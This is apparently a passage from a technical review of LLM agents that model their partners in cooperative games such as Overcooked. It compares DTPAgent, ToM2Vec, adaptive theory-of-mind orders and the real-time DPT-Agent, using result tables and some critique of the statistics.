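*Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DTPAgent, which plays Overcooked by simulating many possible futures before each move, without writing a description of its partner. One language model predicts the partner's action in a given state, and another predicts the next state and the reward. Neither model is trained on the game. Their prompts include examples from the current partner's play, with more added as the game goes on.

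For each action it could take now, DTPAgent runs ten simulations. In every simulated step, the partner model supplies the partner's action, the other model supplies the result, and the agent's own later actions are random. The value of an action is the highest total reward in any of its ten simulations, and the agent takes the action with the highest value:

`Q(state, action) = max over simulations of (total simulated reward)`

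`chosen action = the action with the highest Q`

Because the partner model can give different answers in different simulations, several possible partners can influence the decision without the agent having to identify any of them. Scoring each action by its maximum across simulations partly undoes this. Suppose one action leads to 20 points in all ten simulations, while another leads to 40 in one and nothing in the other nine. DTPAgent chooses the second, although its average is only 4 points. Taking the maximum makes sense for the agent's own random moves, since the agent can later choose the good ones, but less sense for the partner's moves, which the agent doesn't control.

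Jing and colleagues built DTPAgent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and compared it with ReAct, Reflexion and ProAgent running on the same model. ReAct is again the single-stage agent. Over 50 games per condition, DTPAgent generally did better than all three, both with human proxies and with the other agents as partners. It also generally beat agents that reinforcement learning had trained on the game. Its own scores with human proxies, along with the accuracy of its partner model, were:

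| Layout | As Player 0 | As Player 1 | Partner's actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 168.8 | 172.0 | 53.1% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 219.2 | 206.0 | 62.4% |
| Coordination Ring | 98.0 | 132.0 | 49.8% |
| Forced Coordination | 108.0 | 54.0 | 51.5% |
| Counter Circuit | 116.8 | 120.0 | 59.3% |

A random guess among the six basic actions would be right about 17% of the time, so the model learned something about its partners. But errors build up quickly in a long simulation. If each prediction has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of five correct predictions in a row is about 5%.

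The forecasts still contributed to the agent's scores, which fell substantially when Jing and colleagues replaced the partner model with random actions, even though the agent simulated the same number of futures. Copying the partner's action from the most similar past state also worked less well than the partner model, and was right only 14% to 24% of the time. These tests are better evidence for the value of prediction than the comparison with ReAct, because ReAct uses far less computation.

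Under DTPAgent's published procedure, choosing the first move of a standard game would take 48,000 predictions (six actions, ten simulations per action, 400 steps per simulation and two predictions per step), though the experiments may well have used shorter simulations. Scores generally rose as the number of simulations per action increased from one to 20, but the researchers acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation. Planning this way would be much too slow to respond to a partner who is already walking towards the pot.

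### ToM2Vec: a prediction that the model doesn't write

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *ToM2Vec* that text is part of the problem, because a sentence about what a partner intends tends to describe one possibility even when several are likely. Their method trains a model to represent its partner's reasoning in internal numbers before it writes anything.

When a language model processes a token, it produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it normally uses to choose the next word. A ToM2Vec agent feeds the hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. It does this ten times, then reasons and acts in ordinary text with those ten states in its context.

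The training targets come from the partner's own thoughts. During training, the partner is a copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, so the researchers can record its reasoning and its hidden states. They take the states at the start and end of the reasoning and at eight points in between. The agent, which sees only its own side of the game, learns to produce ten states that point in the same directions. With ẑ_k for the agent's state and z_k for the partner's, the training minimises

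`loss = 1 − (1/10) × Σ cos(ẑ_k, z_k)`

where cos is 1 for two states that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The agent gets no reward for playing well. When the game begins, it no longer has access to the partner's thoughts.

Under the formula, such a state might cover several possibilities. If the partner's reasoning points towards onions half the time and dishes the other half, the guess with the highest average similarity lies midway between the two. A later step might be able to read both possibilities from that midpoint, or the midpoint might match neither.

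Studies of other models that reason in hidden states disagree on this. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025), the evidence in such states was spread over three or four lines of reasoning on average. In *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), removing the hidden-state steps from a fine-tuned model called Coconut changed its predictions by at most 1%, which suggests the steps had little effect. Neither study tested ToM2Vec.

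Whatever the states contain, they improved play in Overcooked. Sivakumaran and colleagues ran 30 games in each of three layouts with a Qwen3-8B partner. They also asked each agent separately which of six actions its partner would take next:

| Agent | Average score | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning freely | 94.7 | 55.3% |
| Prompted to consider the partner first | 96.4 | 56.3% |
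| Majority choice from three attempts at reasoning | 98.7 | 57.7% |
| Trained to write a summary of the partner's reasoning | 97.6 | 61.3% |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 | 64.0% |
| Told the partner's real next action and intention | 117.7 | |

ToM2Vec's gain of 12 points is a little over half a soup per game, and about half of what the agent could gain from knowing the partner's real intention. Prompting the model to consider its partner achieved only 7% of that possible gain, slightly less than having it reason three times without asking for a prediction. This suggests that writing a prediction helped no more than other uses of extra computation. Mu and colleagues' method, which adjusts how deeply the agent reasons about its partner, scored 98.9.

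In the last row of the table, an agent with a correct description of its partner's next move played better than ToM2Vec, so a definite written prediction can be very useful when it is right. Written predictions in this game may do badly mainly because they are often wrong, and less because they commit to one possibility. A prompt can also ask for several possibilities with a probability for each, which Sivakumaran and colleagues didn't test.

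ToM2Vec scored 9 points higher than the agent trained to write predictions, but its predictions were only 2.7 percentage points more accurate, so accuracy doesn't fully explain its lead. Perhaps the model can act on hidden states more easily than on sentences, or perhaps the training improved its play in a way largely unrelated to prediction.

Results in the other games were weaker:

| Game | Untrained | Prompted to consider the partner | Trained to write predictions | ToM2Vec |
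|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 62% | 68% | 64% | 71% |
| Hanabi score, out of 25 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Decrypto, secret codes guessed as a teammate | 10.4% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Decrypto, secret codes intercepted as an opponent | 87.4% | 88.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |

None of the five comparisons in Sivakumaran and colleagues' appendix shows a significant improvement in negotiation deals, although they call the improvement significant. In Hanabi and both Decrypto roles, ToM2Vec significantly outperformed the untrained model but not the model trained to write predictions. The evidence that hidden states work better than words therefore comes almost entirely from Overcooked, where the difference was significant in all three layouts.

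The training carried over to unfamiliar partners. With GPT-5.4 as the partner, ToM2Vec scored 17.3 points more than the untrained model on average, and with Gemma-4, a small open model from Google, it scored about 8 points more. This transfer matters because training requires the partner's private reasoning, which a developer usually can't get from someone else's model. The ten extra steps added 1.15 seconds to decisions that already took about 11.5 seconds, much less than several additional calls would add.

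A drawback of ToM2Vec is that nobody can read the prediction in the agent's hidden states. The code around Hypothetical Minds, by contrast, can compare each written guess with what the partner did and drop the ones that fail. A developer who wants to know what a ToM2Vec agent expects has to question it separately, and its answer may not match the action its hidden states led it to take.

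## Adaptive theory of mind: when both partners predict each other

A two-stage agent usually predicts its partner's action as if the partner weren't predicting anything. If the partner is also a two-stage agent, both forecasts can fail because each ignores the other's prediction. Mu and colleagues compare this to two drivers who meet on a narrow road and swerve to the same side to avoid each other. Their March 2026 study tests language-model agents that reason about each other to different depths.

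There were already signs that more theory of mind doesn't always help. *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) suggested that a high level of it may not be enough for cooperation, and proposed matching agents with partners whose actions match the agents' expectations. Mu and colleagues instead change the agent while keeping its partner the same.

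### Orders of theory of mind

An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. It may know what the partner did last, but it doesn't predict what the partner will choose next. An order-1 agent predicts what an order-0 partner would do and chooses the best response. An order-2 agent assumes its partner is an order-1 agent that is predicting an order-0 agent.

Write Q for the total reward the team can expect from an action in state s, with later rewards counting for less. For agent i and partner j, the recursion is:

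`order 0: a_i = the action with the highest Q(s, a_i)`

`order k: b_j = the action an order-(k − 1) partner would take in s`

`         a_i = the action with the highest Q(s, b_j, a_i)`

The formulas describe what a perfectly rational player would choose. The language model approximates that choice when prompted for an action, without any part of the agent calculating Q. Order 0 is single-stage prompting, and order 1 is an ordinary two-stage agent. Mu and colleagues stop at order 2 because deeper reasoning is demanding and people seldom seem to go further.

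They describe the two-stage design explicitly and credit it to earlier agents, including ProAgent. But they leave out ProAgent's verification step, arguing that current models are reliable enough for most planning tasks and that checking adds delay and complexity.

### One level deeper than an opponent

The same recursion appeared earlier in competitive games. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) numbers its levels from 1, so its level 2 corresponds to order 1. To predict an opponent's move, the method gives that opponent's public history to the language model in a new session. It then includes the predicted moves in the prompt for the player's own move.

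In one of their games, five players each pick a whole number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins the round. If the others choose at random, their average will be near 50, so 40 is a good guess. If the others work that out, 32 is better. In another game, five residents bid each day for enough water for one person and lose health when they go without. GPT-4 played ten games against each type of opponent, and the table averages over seven types:

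| GPT-4's method | Guessing rounds won | Days survived, out of 10 | Tokens per guessing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move only | 16% | 6.5 | 14,900 |
| Free reasoning | 42% | 7.4 | 25,100 |
| Prediction and move in one call | 40% | 6.2 | 32,100 |
| Draft, feedback and revision | 37% | 7.7 | 152,400 |
| K-level reasoning, level 2 | 65% | 9.0 | 124,900 |

This comparison includes the free-reasoning condition that many other comparisons lack. Requiring a prediction within one call did no better than free reasoning in the guessing game and worse in the auction. Separate sessions for the opponents did much better, although they used about four times as many tokens as the one-call prediction. Nearly all the additional tokens were input, so longer written reasoning doesn't explain the gain. The revision method used even more tokens and won far less often. Zhang and colleagues found that the separate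 sessions also gave more accurate predictions of the other players' numbers, starting in the first round.

Against level-2 opponents, moving up to level 3 raised GPT-4's share of rounds won from 52% to 60% and its survival from 6.8 to 8.3 days. Against opponents who gave only a move, the extra level lowered the share from 82% to 77% and left survival unchanged. The researchers suggest that thinking one level deeper than the opponent helps, while two levels may be too many. The drop of 5 percentage points is weak evidence that two levels are too many, because each condition had only ten games.

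Deeper reasoning can also leave both players worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two level-1 players cooperated in all ten games, while two level-3 players betrayed each other in all ten.

### When two predictions clash

In a contest, the player who reasons one level deeper than the opponent has the advantage. Partners share the reward, so it doesn't matter which of them reasons one level deeper, but they have a problem if neither does. Mu and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents choose A or B at the same time, for 15 rounds. Each agent earns 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. In the simplest version, each agent knows only its partner's choice in the previous round.

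The game begins just after a clash. Agents that have coordinated once tend to keep doing so, and about half of all games with random first moves would have succeeded by luck. Suppose both agents have just chosen A:

| Agent | What it expects the partner to do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | Makes no prediction | Avoids the partner's last choice and switches to B |
| Order 1 | Switch to B | Stays with A |
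| Order 2 | Stay with A | Switches to B |

Two order-0 agents both switch to B, clash again, and then switch back. Two order-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay with A and clash. When an order-0 agent plays an order-1 agent, the order-0 agent switches and the order-1 agent stays. They score, and by the same reasoning they stay on different options for the rest of the game.

Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times with Llama-3.3-70B. Matched pairs, whose orders differ by one, scored the maximum of 75 points in every run. All other pairs scored 0 in every run, although two players tossing coins would average 37.5. The researchers used a low temperature and the same random seed throughout, so 30 runs are only slightly stronger evidence than a few would be. The runs mainly show that the model reliably follows the reasoning in the table.

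The effect is also large in three more complicated tasks and in a version of the game where agents see how often the partner has chosen each option. In the two grid tasks, each agent must reach its own goal without entering the other's square or swapping places with it. The second grid is narrower, so one agent has to move away from its goal to let the other pass. The Overcooked kitchen is a fully symmetrical version of Cramped Room. For these three tasks, the table gives the average number of steps to finish. A failed run counts as the step limit, which is 30 on the grids and 100 in the kitchen. Where the table gives two figures, the agents also swapped positions.

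| Orders of the two agents | Game with counts, points | First grid, steps | Second grid, steps | Overcooked, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 16.0 / 22.0 | 28.2 / 30.0 | 30.0 / 29.9 | 95.0 / 99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75.0 / 75.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 8.1 / 7.1 | 44.2 / 43.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 75.0 / 75.0 | 6.1 / 5.9 | 7.1 / 7.9 | 48.9 / 51.0 |

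In the kitchen, two single-stage agents never finished within 100 steps. When one agent predicted its partner's action first, the pair finished in about 44 steps. When both did, the average rose to 96. A developer who tested a two-stage agent only with single-stage partners would see a large improvement, but nearly all of it would disappear if both agents were two-stage.

Prediction helps here when the partner reasons one level above or below the agent. In the two-option game, though, the two agents only need one order to be odd and the other even. An order-3 agent would make the same choices as an order-1 agent, so it would succeed with an order-0 partner three levels below it.

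Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, find the same repetition in a simplified version of a negotiation game used to test K-level reasoning. If an order-0 player claims some of the items, an order-1 player claims the rest, and an order-2 player claims the same items as the order-0 player, so an observer can't tell order 0 from order 2 by watching the game.

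### Learning the partner's order

An agent that meets a new partner doesn't know the partner's theory-of-mind order. Mu and colleagues propose an adaptive agent that keeps three models of its partner, one each for orders 0, 1 and 2. Before each move, all three models predict the partner's action. The agent selects one prediction, responds to it, and then checks all three against what the partner did. If the order-1 model is right, the agent acts as an order-2 agent would.

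The researchers tried two standard methods for choosing among the models. Follow-the-Leader counts each model's mistakes and uses the one with the fewest. Hedge gives each model a weight w, which starts at 1, and picks a model at random with probability proportional to its weight. After every move, it updates the weights:

`w ← w × e^(−loss)`

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, so a mistake cuts a model's weight to about 37% of what it was. Suppose both players have just chosen A and the partner is order 1. The partner stays with A, and the weights change as follows:

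| Model of the partner | Prediction | New weight | Chance of selection, before | Chance of selection, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | B | 0.37 | 33% | 21% |
| Order 1 | A | 1.00 | 33% | 58% |
| Order 2 | B | 0.37 | 33% | 21% |

If the agent clashes with this partner again, the correct model's chance rises to 79%. Once the two choose differently, all three models predict that the partner will repeat its choice. The weights then stop changing, but it no longer matters which model the agent uses.

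Follow-the-Leader scored 70 points with an order-1 partner. The procedure produces this score if the agent breaks the initial tie by using the order-0 model, because it then loses the first round, switches to the order-1 model and wins the other 14. It scored 75 with partners of order 0 or 2. Hedge scored slightly lower with those partners, about 73, because it sometimes picked the wrong model at random.

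Two adaptive agents using Follow-the-Leader scored 0 points together. They start with the same model of their partner, so both stay with A. Each then concludes that its partner is order 1 and will stay again, so both switch to B. After this second clash, all three models have made one mistake, and the cycle starts again. Each agent adapts correctly to its partner's last move, but both adapt in the same way at the same time.

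Two Hedge agents averaged 68.17 points, so they lost fewer than one and a half rounds out of 15. They do better because each picks a model at random, so they eventually pick models that lead to different moves. On the grids, Hedge pairs took 7.6 and 8.6 steps, compared with 20.9 and 27.2 for Follow-the-Leader pairs. In Overcooked the two methods were about equal, at 50.5 and 51.2 steps, probably because a busy kitchen gives two identical agents more chances to start acting differently.

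In a separate Overcooked test, Mu and colleagues paired each type of agent with a mixture of partners, including two that don't use a language model:

| Agent | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Order 0 | 64.6 |
| Order 1 | 56.0 |
| Order 2 | 60.4 |
| Planning program | 54.1 |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning (PBT) | 49.1 |
| Adaptive, Follow-the-Leader | 48.1 |
| Adaptive, Hedge | 49.2 |

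An ordinary two-stage agent (order 1) took about 9 fewer steps than a single-stage agent, and adapting to the partner cut another 7 or 8. The trained agent, which used no language model, did as well as the adaptive agents but had to be trained on the game first.

The adaptive agent mostly treated the planning program and the trained agent as order 0. Order 2 received most of the remaining weight, up to 36%. Mu and colleagues note that orders 0 and 2 sometimes lead to the same decision. The weights therefore show which model best predicts the partner, which is all the agent needs, but they don't reliably measure how the partner thinks.

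### Why the estimate is kept outside the model

Zhang and Sarkar's results suggest that a simpler design, in which the language model works out the partner's depth from the history, would be unreliable even with newer models. They built four games in which almost every depth up to 10 leads to a different action. When the prompt described the opponent's depth, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, usually because it stopped one level short.

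The models then had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's past moves. In the game closest to a well-known experiment, they were still right 81% to 91% of the time. Accuracy was 55% to 66% in a five-player game, 10% to 18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game. These tests are harder than telling three orders apart, and the past moves included some random variation. The results still support keeping score in ordinary code, which can count mistakes perfectly.

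Some models also don't adjust their depth of reasoning as a game goes on. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes through a ten-round game in which four players decide how much to put into a shared pot. People typically contribute less as the rounds pass. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size, and Teo concludes that the models reason at one level throughout. Qwen 2.5 is an old model family, so newer models may be more flexible.

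### Counting the calls

An order-k agent needs k + 1 calls per decision, because it has to simulate a partner one order below it before it chooses. The adaptive agent needs one call for its order-0 model of the partner, two for the order-1 model, three for the order-2 model and one for its own action, for a total of seven.

The agent can avoid some of these calls by reusing answers. The order-2 model contains a simulated order-0 partner, which the agent has already produced as its first model, so reusing it brings the total down to six. If the agent then decides to rely on the order-0 model, the order-2 model already contains the best response to it, so five calls are enough.

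| Agent | Calls per decision, no reuse | Calls per decision, with reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Order 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Order 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adaptive, orders 0 to 2 | 7 | 5 or 6 |
| K-level reasoning, five players, level 2 | 5 | 5 |
| K-level reasoning, five players, level 3 | 21 | 10 |

These counts follow from the published procedures and exclude calls repeated after an unusable answer. With more than two players, the number of calls rises quickly because each simulated opponent has to simulate everyone else.

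The adaptive agent can shorten the delay by running some calls at the same time. The longest sequence in which each call needs the previous answer is four calls. With Follow-the-Leader, the agent can act as soon as it has the leading model's prediction and its own response. It can finish the other predictions while the move is under way, since it needs them only to score the models.

### Where the matching of orders matters less

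Mu and colleagues also tested a three-option version of the game, which gives an agent two ways to avoid its partner instead of one. They raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 to make choices more random. With one round of memory, the pairs that had all scored 0 now averaged between 40.5 and 66 points, and matched pairs averaged between 46.5 and 74. Random play would earn 50. In one seating, a matched pair of orders 1 and 2 did worse than four of the five mismatched combinations.

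The researchers conclude that matching matters most when few combinations of actions work and the agents choose rationally. They changed the number of options and the temperature together, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. Their main tasks closely fit these conditions, since the kitchen is symmetrical and the two-option game starts with a clash. The advantage may be much smaller elsewhere. In the ToM2Vec comparison on other Overcooked layouts, the adaptive method beat free reasoning by only about a fifth of a soup per game.

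Llama-3.3-70B is also well behind current models. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games against copies of themselves, with no history or communication. The hardest games were those that reward players for making different choices. On a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome and 0 is the game-theoretic benchmark, several open models scored below −0.5. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly every type of game, so identical reasoning doesn't always lead to a clash.

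### Giving identical agents different roles

The matched pairs succeed because their two agents reason differently, and there are cheaper ways to create a difference. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested pairs of identical agents that had ten steps to collect eight targets. In one setting, only one agent could take each target, so the pair had to split up. In another, both agents had to choose the same target at the same moment. The researchers ran 150 games per setting with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

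| Agent | Success when splitting up | Success when meeting | Success when targets were mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Prediction, then best response | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Division of work by role | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Prediction helped agents split up but made it harder for them to meet, even though the predictions were only about 30% accurate when splitting up and above 90% accurate when meeting. A wrong prediction can still send an agent towards a target its partner hasn't chosen, which is all that splitting up requires. When agents need to meet, free reasoning already leads both to the same obvious target, and adding a prediction can lead them to choose different ones.

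The third agent makes no prediction. Its prompt names it the leader or the follower, and it has to work out from the scene whether the pair should meet, split up or take turns, and which part belongs to its role. At temperature 0, agents given the same instructions without different roles succeeded in 0.7% of games that required splitting up. Calling the agents A0 and A1 raised that to 92.7%, and calling them leader and follower raised it to 100%. In one scenario, though, agents given roles but no instructions for dividing the work never finished the splitting-up games at that temperature.

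Roles are a good solution when one developer runs both agents. Agents from different developers may have no agreed roles, and they often can't predict how the other will interpret a signal. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to show the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5.

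In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched on the light to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each model's reasoning described its own interpretation as the usual or natural one. When the prompt stated that the partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 showed its partner the animal about 5% of the time, instead of about 75%. The rest of the time, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner couldn't tell from the light which animal it was.

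More reasoning helped some models in this game and hurt others. Results improved when Hayler and colleagues told both players to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as easily be reversed. The agents then consistently paid to show the animal and took the guaranteed 5 points, so they didn't need to predict how their partner would interpret the light.

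## DPT-Agent: predicting a partner in real time

Most tests of language-model agents stop the game while the model writes, so taking 20 seconds to make a forecast instead of a tenth of a second doesn't lower the score. In a live game, the partner keeps moving while the model writes. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built games that advance at a fixed rate whether or not the agent has finished thinking. If the agent doesn't answer in time, the game makes a default move for it, which in Overcooked is to stand still.

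In the Overcooked test, the partner was a script that carried onions to a pot or a counter. One agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers briefly, and another used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length. Even with one game step every six minutes, the R1 agent scored 0.00 on a scale where 1 is the best result observed. The V3 agent scored 0.57. A third agent, which ran both models in parallel and gave V3 access to R1's unfinished reasoning, scored 0.89.

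Newer models have the same problem. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested agents on six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. When the games paused for each answer, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a much faster model called Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. These games have no partner to predict, so the results show how delay hurts performance in general, and a prediction step can only add to that delay.

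### How a forecast goes stale

The latency of a decision, meaning the time between an observation and the action chosen in response to it, is roughly:

`latency = sum over sequential calls of (input processing + output tokens × time per token)`

Wen and colleagues measured about 0.047 seconds per token with DeepSeek's public service, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take 47 seconds. A prediction written in the same call as the action adds only the time needed to generate its own tokens. A separate call also adds a second round of input processing, and deeper theory of mind adds further calls. Two calls that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so together they take only as long as the slower one.

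The game may add a further delay before it accepts the action, so Pan and colleagues also measure action age, the time from the observation until the action takes effect. In one of their Snake games, turning left was safe when the model received the board state. But the response took 824 milliseconds and the game advanced every 667, so the snake moved down a square before turning, and the turn led it into a deadly decoy.

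Here is an example with a partner, using assumed values. The kitchen advances every 0.25 seconds, each call needs 0.3 seconds to process its input, and the model writes a token every 0.02 seconds. The forecast is 60 tokens long and the action 40:

`forecast: 0.3 + 60 × 0.02 = 1.5 seconds`

`action: 0.3 + 40 × 0.02 = 1.1 seconds`

The partner is holding an onion four steps from the pot and needs a fifth step to put it in:

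| Time | Partner | Two-stage agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts walking to the pot | Starts the forecast |
| 1.25 s | Puts the onion in the pot | Still writing the forecast |
| 1.5 s | Walks away | Finishes the forecast that the partner will use the pot |
| 2.6 s | Is fetching another onion | Steps aside to leave the pot free |

The agent predicts the right action, and a turn-based test would count the prediction as correct. In the live game, though, the agent moves aside more than a second after its partner has finished at the pot. If it had made only the action call, it would have moved after 1.1 seconds, just before the partner put the onion in.

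A faster model would help, and so would predicting something that stays true for longer. In this game, a prediction of the partner's next step is out of date after a quarter of a second, while a prediction of their next skill might hold for a few seconds. A description such as "this partner always cooks the beef" can stay useful for the whole game.

### How DPT-Agent divides the work

DPT-Agent makes predictions of this longer-lasting kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind ProAgent, present it in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*. They built it for a harder version of Overcooked that runs in real time at four steps a second. The two cooks make burgers worth 15 to 25 points each. Beef left on the heat too long burns and starts a fire, and the team loses 10 points for each missed order or wrong dish.

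The agent's name refers to dual process theory, the idea in psychology that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. The fast part of DPT-Agent is a finite-state machine, a program that switches between a fixed set of states according to simple rules. By default, it works on the order with the least time left. It chooses a skill, such as preparing lettuce, and a path-finding program turns the skill into moves, all without calling a language model.

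The slow part uses a language model in three modules. The theory-of-mind module reads the history of the game and describes, in under 100 words, the partner's habits and how the agent should adapt to them. The reflection module reviews what has gone well or badly and writes guidelines. The code generator turns both texts into urgent tasks for the finite-state machine, often conditional ones, such as preparing beef if fewer than three pieces are cooked or cooking. The machine works through these tasks once and then returns to its default behaviour.

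`belief = LLM(history, previous belief)`

`guidelines = LLM(history, latest belief, previous guidelines)`

`rules = LLM(recent history, latest belief, latest guidelines)`

`skill = finite-state machine(rules, current state)`

The cook keeps working during all three calls because the finite-state machine continues to follow its existing rules. The code generator uses the latest belief and guidelines without waiting for new ones. It also reads the recent history directly, so something the partner has just done can affect the cook after one call. A new description of the partner's habits takes two calls in sequence to affect the cook, because the theory-of-mind module has to finish it before the code generator can write rules based on it. A lesson that also goes through the reflection module takes three calls.

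Zhang and colleagues measure latency from the request for new rules until the rules arrive, which leaves out the time spent describing the partner. The schedule can add much more. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier study by the same group, the theory-of-mind module ran every 75 time steps and the code generator every 25. Suppose DPT-Agent used those intervals and each call took two seconds. If the partner changed habits just after an update, the module's description of the new habits could take up to 29 seconds to affect the cook:

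`19 (next theory-of-mind run) + 2 (call) + 6 (next code run) + 2 (call) = 29 seconds`

That is almost a quarter of a 125-second game, and a faster model could save at most four seconds of it. Running the module more often would save more time, but it would also require more calls unless the agent could detect when its prediction had changed enough to matter.

### Scores with scripted partners

Zhang and colleagues first paired the agent with three scripted partners, which specialised in preparing beef, preparing lettuce and assembling burgers. Recognising the partner's speciality should be useful here. The baselines were ReAct and Reflexion, which also served as baselines for Hypothetical Minds, adapted to write rules in the same format as DPT-Agent. Here are eight of the 17 model settings, in order of DPT-Agent's latency:

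| Model | Latency | ReAct | Reflexion | DPT-Agent without theory of mind | Full DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.1 s | −6.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4 s | 29.2 | 33.3 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 s | 35.7 | 39.2 | 18.7 | 39.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 7.7 s | 7.0 | 33.5 | 44.8 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 10.1 s | 33.8 | −2.7 | 51.0 | 61.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 24.1 s | −10.0 | 4.8 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
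| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 34.6 s | 20.7 | 21.0 | 56.7 | 74.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 36.0 s | −43.0 | −42.0 | 65.8 | 55.2 |
| Reported overall, all settings | 10.1 s | 11.8 | 15.5 | 44.2 | 46.6 |

DPT-Agent scored about 30 points more than the baselines overall, and the theory-of-mind module accounts for only 2.4 of them. Much of the rest probably comes from the finite-state machine. According to the prompts, the model in ReAct has to supply enough tasks to keep the agent busy, while the agent in DPT-Agent prepares the most urgent order automatically. A model that responds slowly or makes mistakes therefore hurts performance much less in DPT-Agent.

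The module raised the score in ten settings and lowered it in six. I excluded the remaining setting, QwQ-32B, because the paper lists the same four numbers for its scores and its latencies.

The largest gains were 21 points with GPT-4o and 18 points with DeepSeek-R1 671B, and the largest loss was 11 points with o3-mini at high effort. Only the gain with DeepSeek-R1 671B is more than twice its standard error, and one such result in 16 comparisons is close to what chance would produce. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the module fails when the model is poor at theory of mind. That may be true of some models, but DeepSeek-V3 also did worse with the module, even though it had the best score without it.

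The module could identify a partner's speciality. About 20 seconds into a game with the beef partner, DeepSeek-R1 70B generated a note that the partner kept preparing and passing beef, with a recommendation that the agent handle lettuce, bread and assembly. The agent still had to turn this recommendation into valid rules. Zhang and colleagues report that many models, especially small ones, made errors in the code that the agent had no way to check.

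### Slow reasoning models

With ReAct, o3-mini scored worse the more it reasoned, falling from 7 points at low effort to −43 at high effort. At high effort, it took 39 seconds per response and contributed to no completed orders. In DPT-Agent without the theory-of-mind module, more reasoning raised the score from 44.8 to 65.8. DeepSeek-R1 671B, which took about 35 seconds to write new rules, scored highest in the experiment with the full agent.

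Slow models may have done well partly because they seldom interfered with the finite-state machine. In a single-player version of the same kitchen, the machine alone scored 65 points, more than any agent that used a language model. The best of those agents, DPT-Agent with DeepSeek-R1 70B, scored 60. Some fast models made the machine much worse. For example, the score fell to 1 with Qwen2.5-32B, which wrote new rules in under two seconds.

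A model that needs 35 seconds can change the rules only about three times in a 125-second game, so the finite-state machine spends most of the game following rules that already work well. This could explain the slow models' scores, as could better reasoning. A two-player test of the finite-state machine by itself would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison with scripted partners doesn't include one.

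### Playing with people

Zhang and colleagues then recruited 71 university students, 68 of whom provided valid data. Each student used one of two maps and played two games with each of four agents. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, and this time ReAct and Reflexion also had a finite-state machine.

| Agent | First map, 36 people | Second map, 32 people |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99.0 | 115.0 |
| Reflexion | 97.8 | 119.7 |
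| DPT-Agent without theory of mind | 103.2 | 152.0 |
| Full DPT-Agent | 111.5 | 160.6 |

With human partners on the first map, DPT-Agent without the theory-of-mind module was only 4 points ahead of ReAct, compared with 57 points with scripted partners and the same model. The human partners differed from the scripts in many ways, but the smaller gap would be expected if the finite-state machine had produced much of the earlier lead. On the second map, DPT-Agent still led both baselines by more than 30 points, so writing reflections in the background probably helped there.

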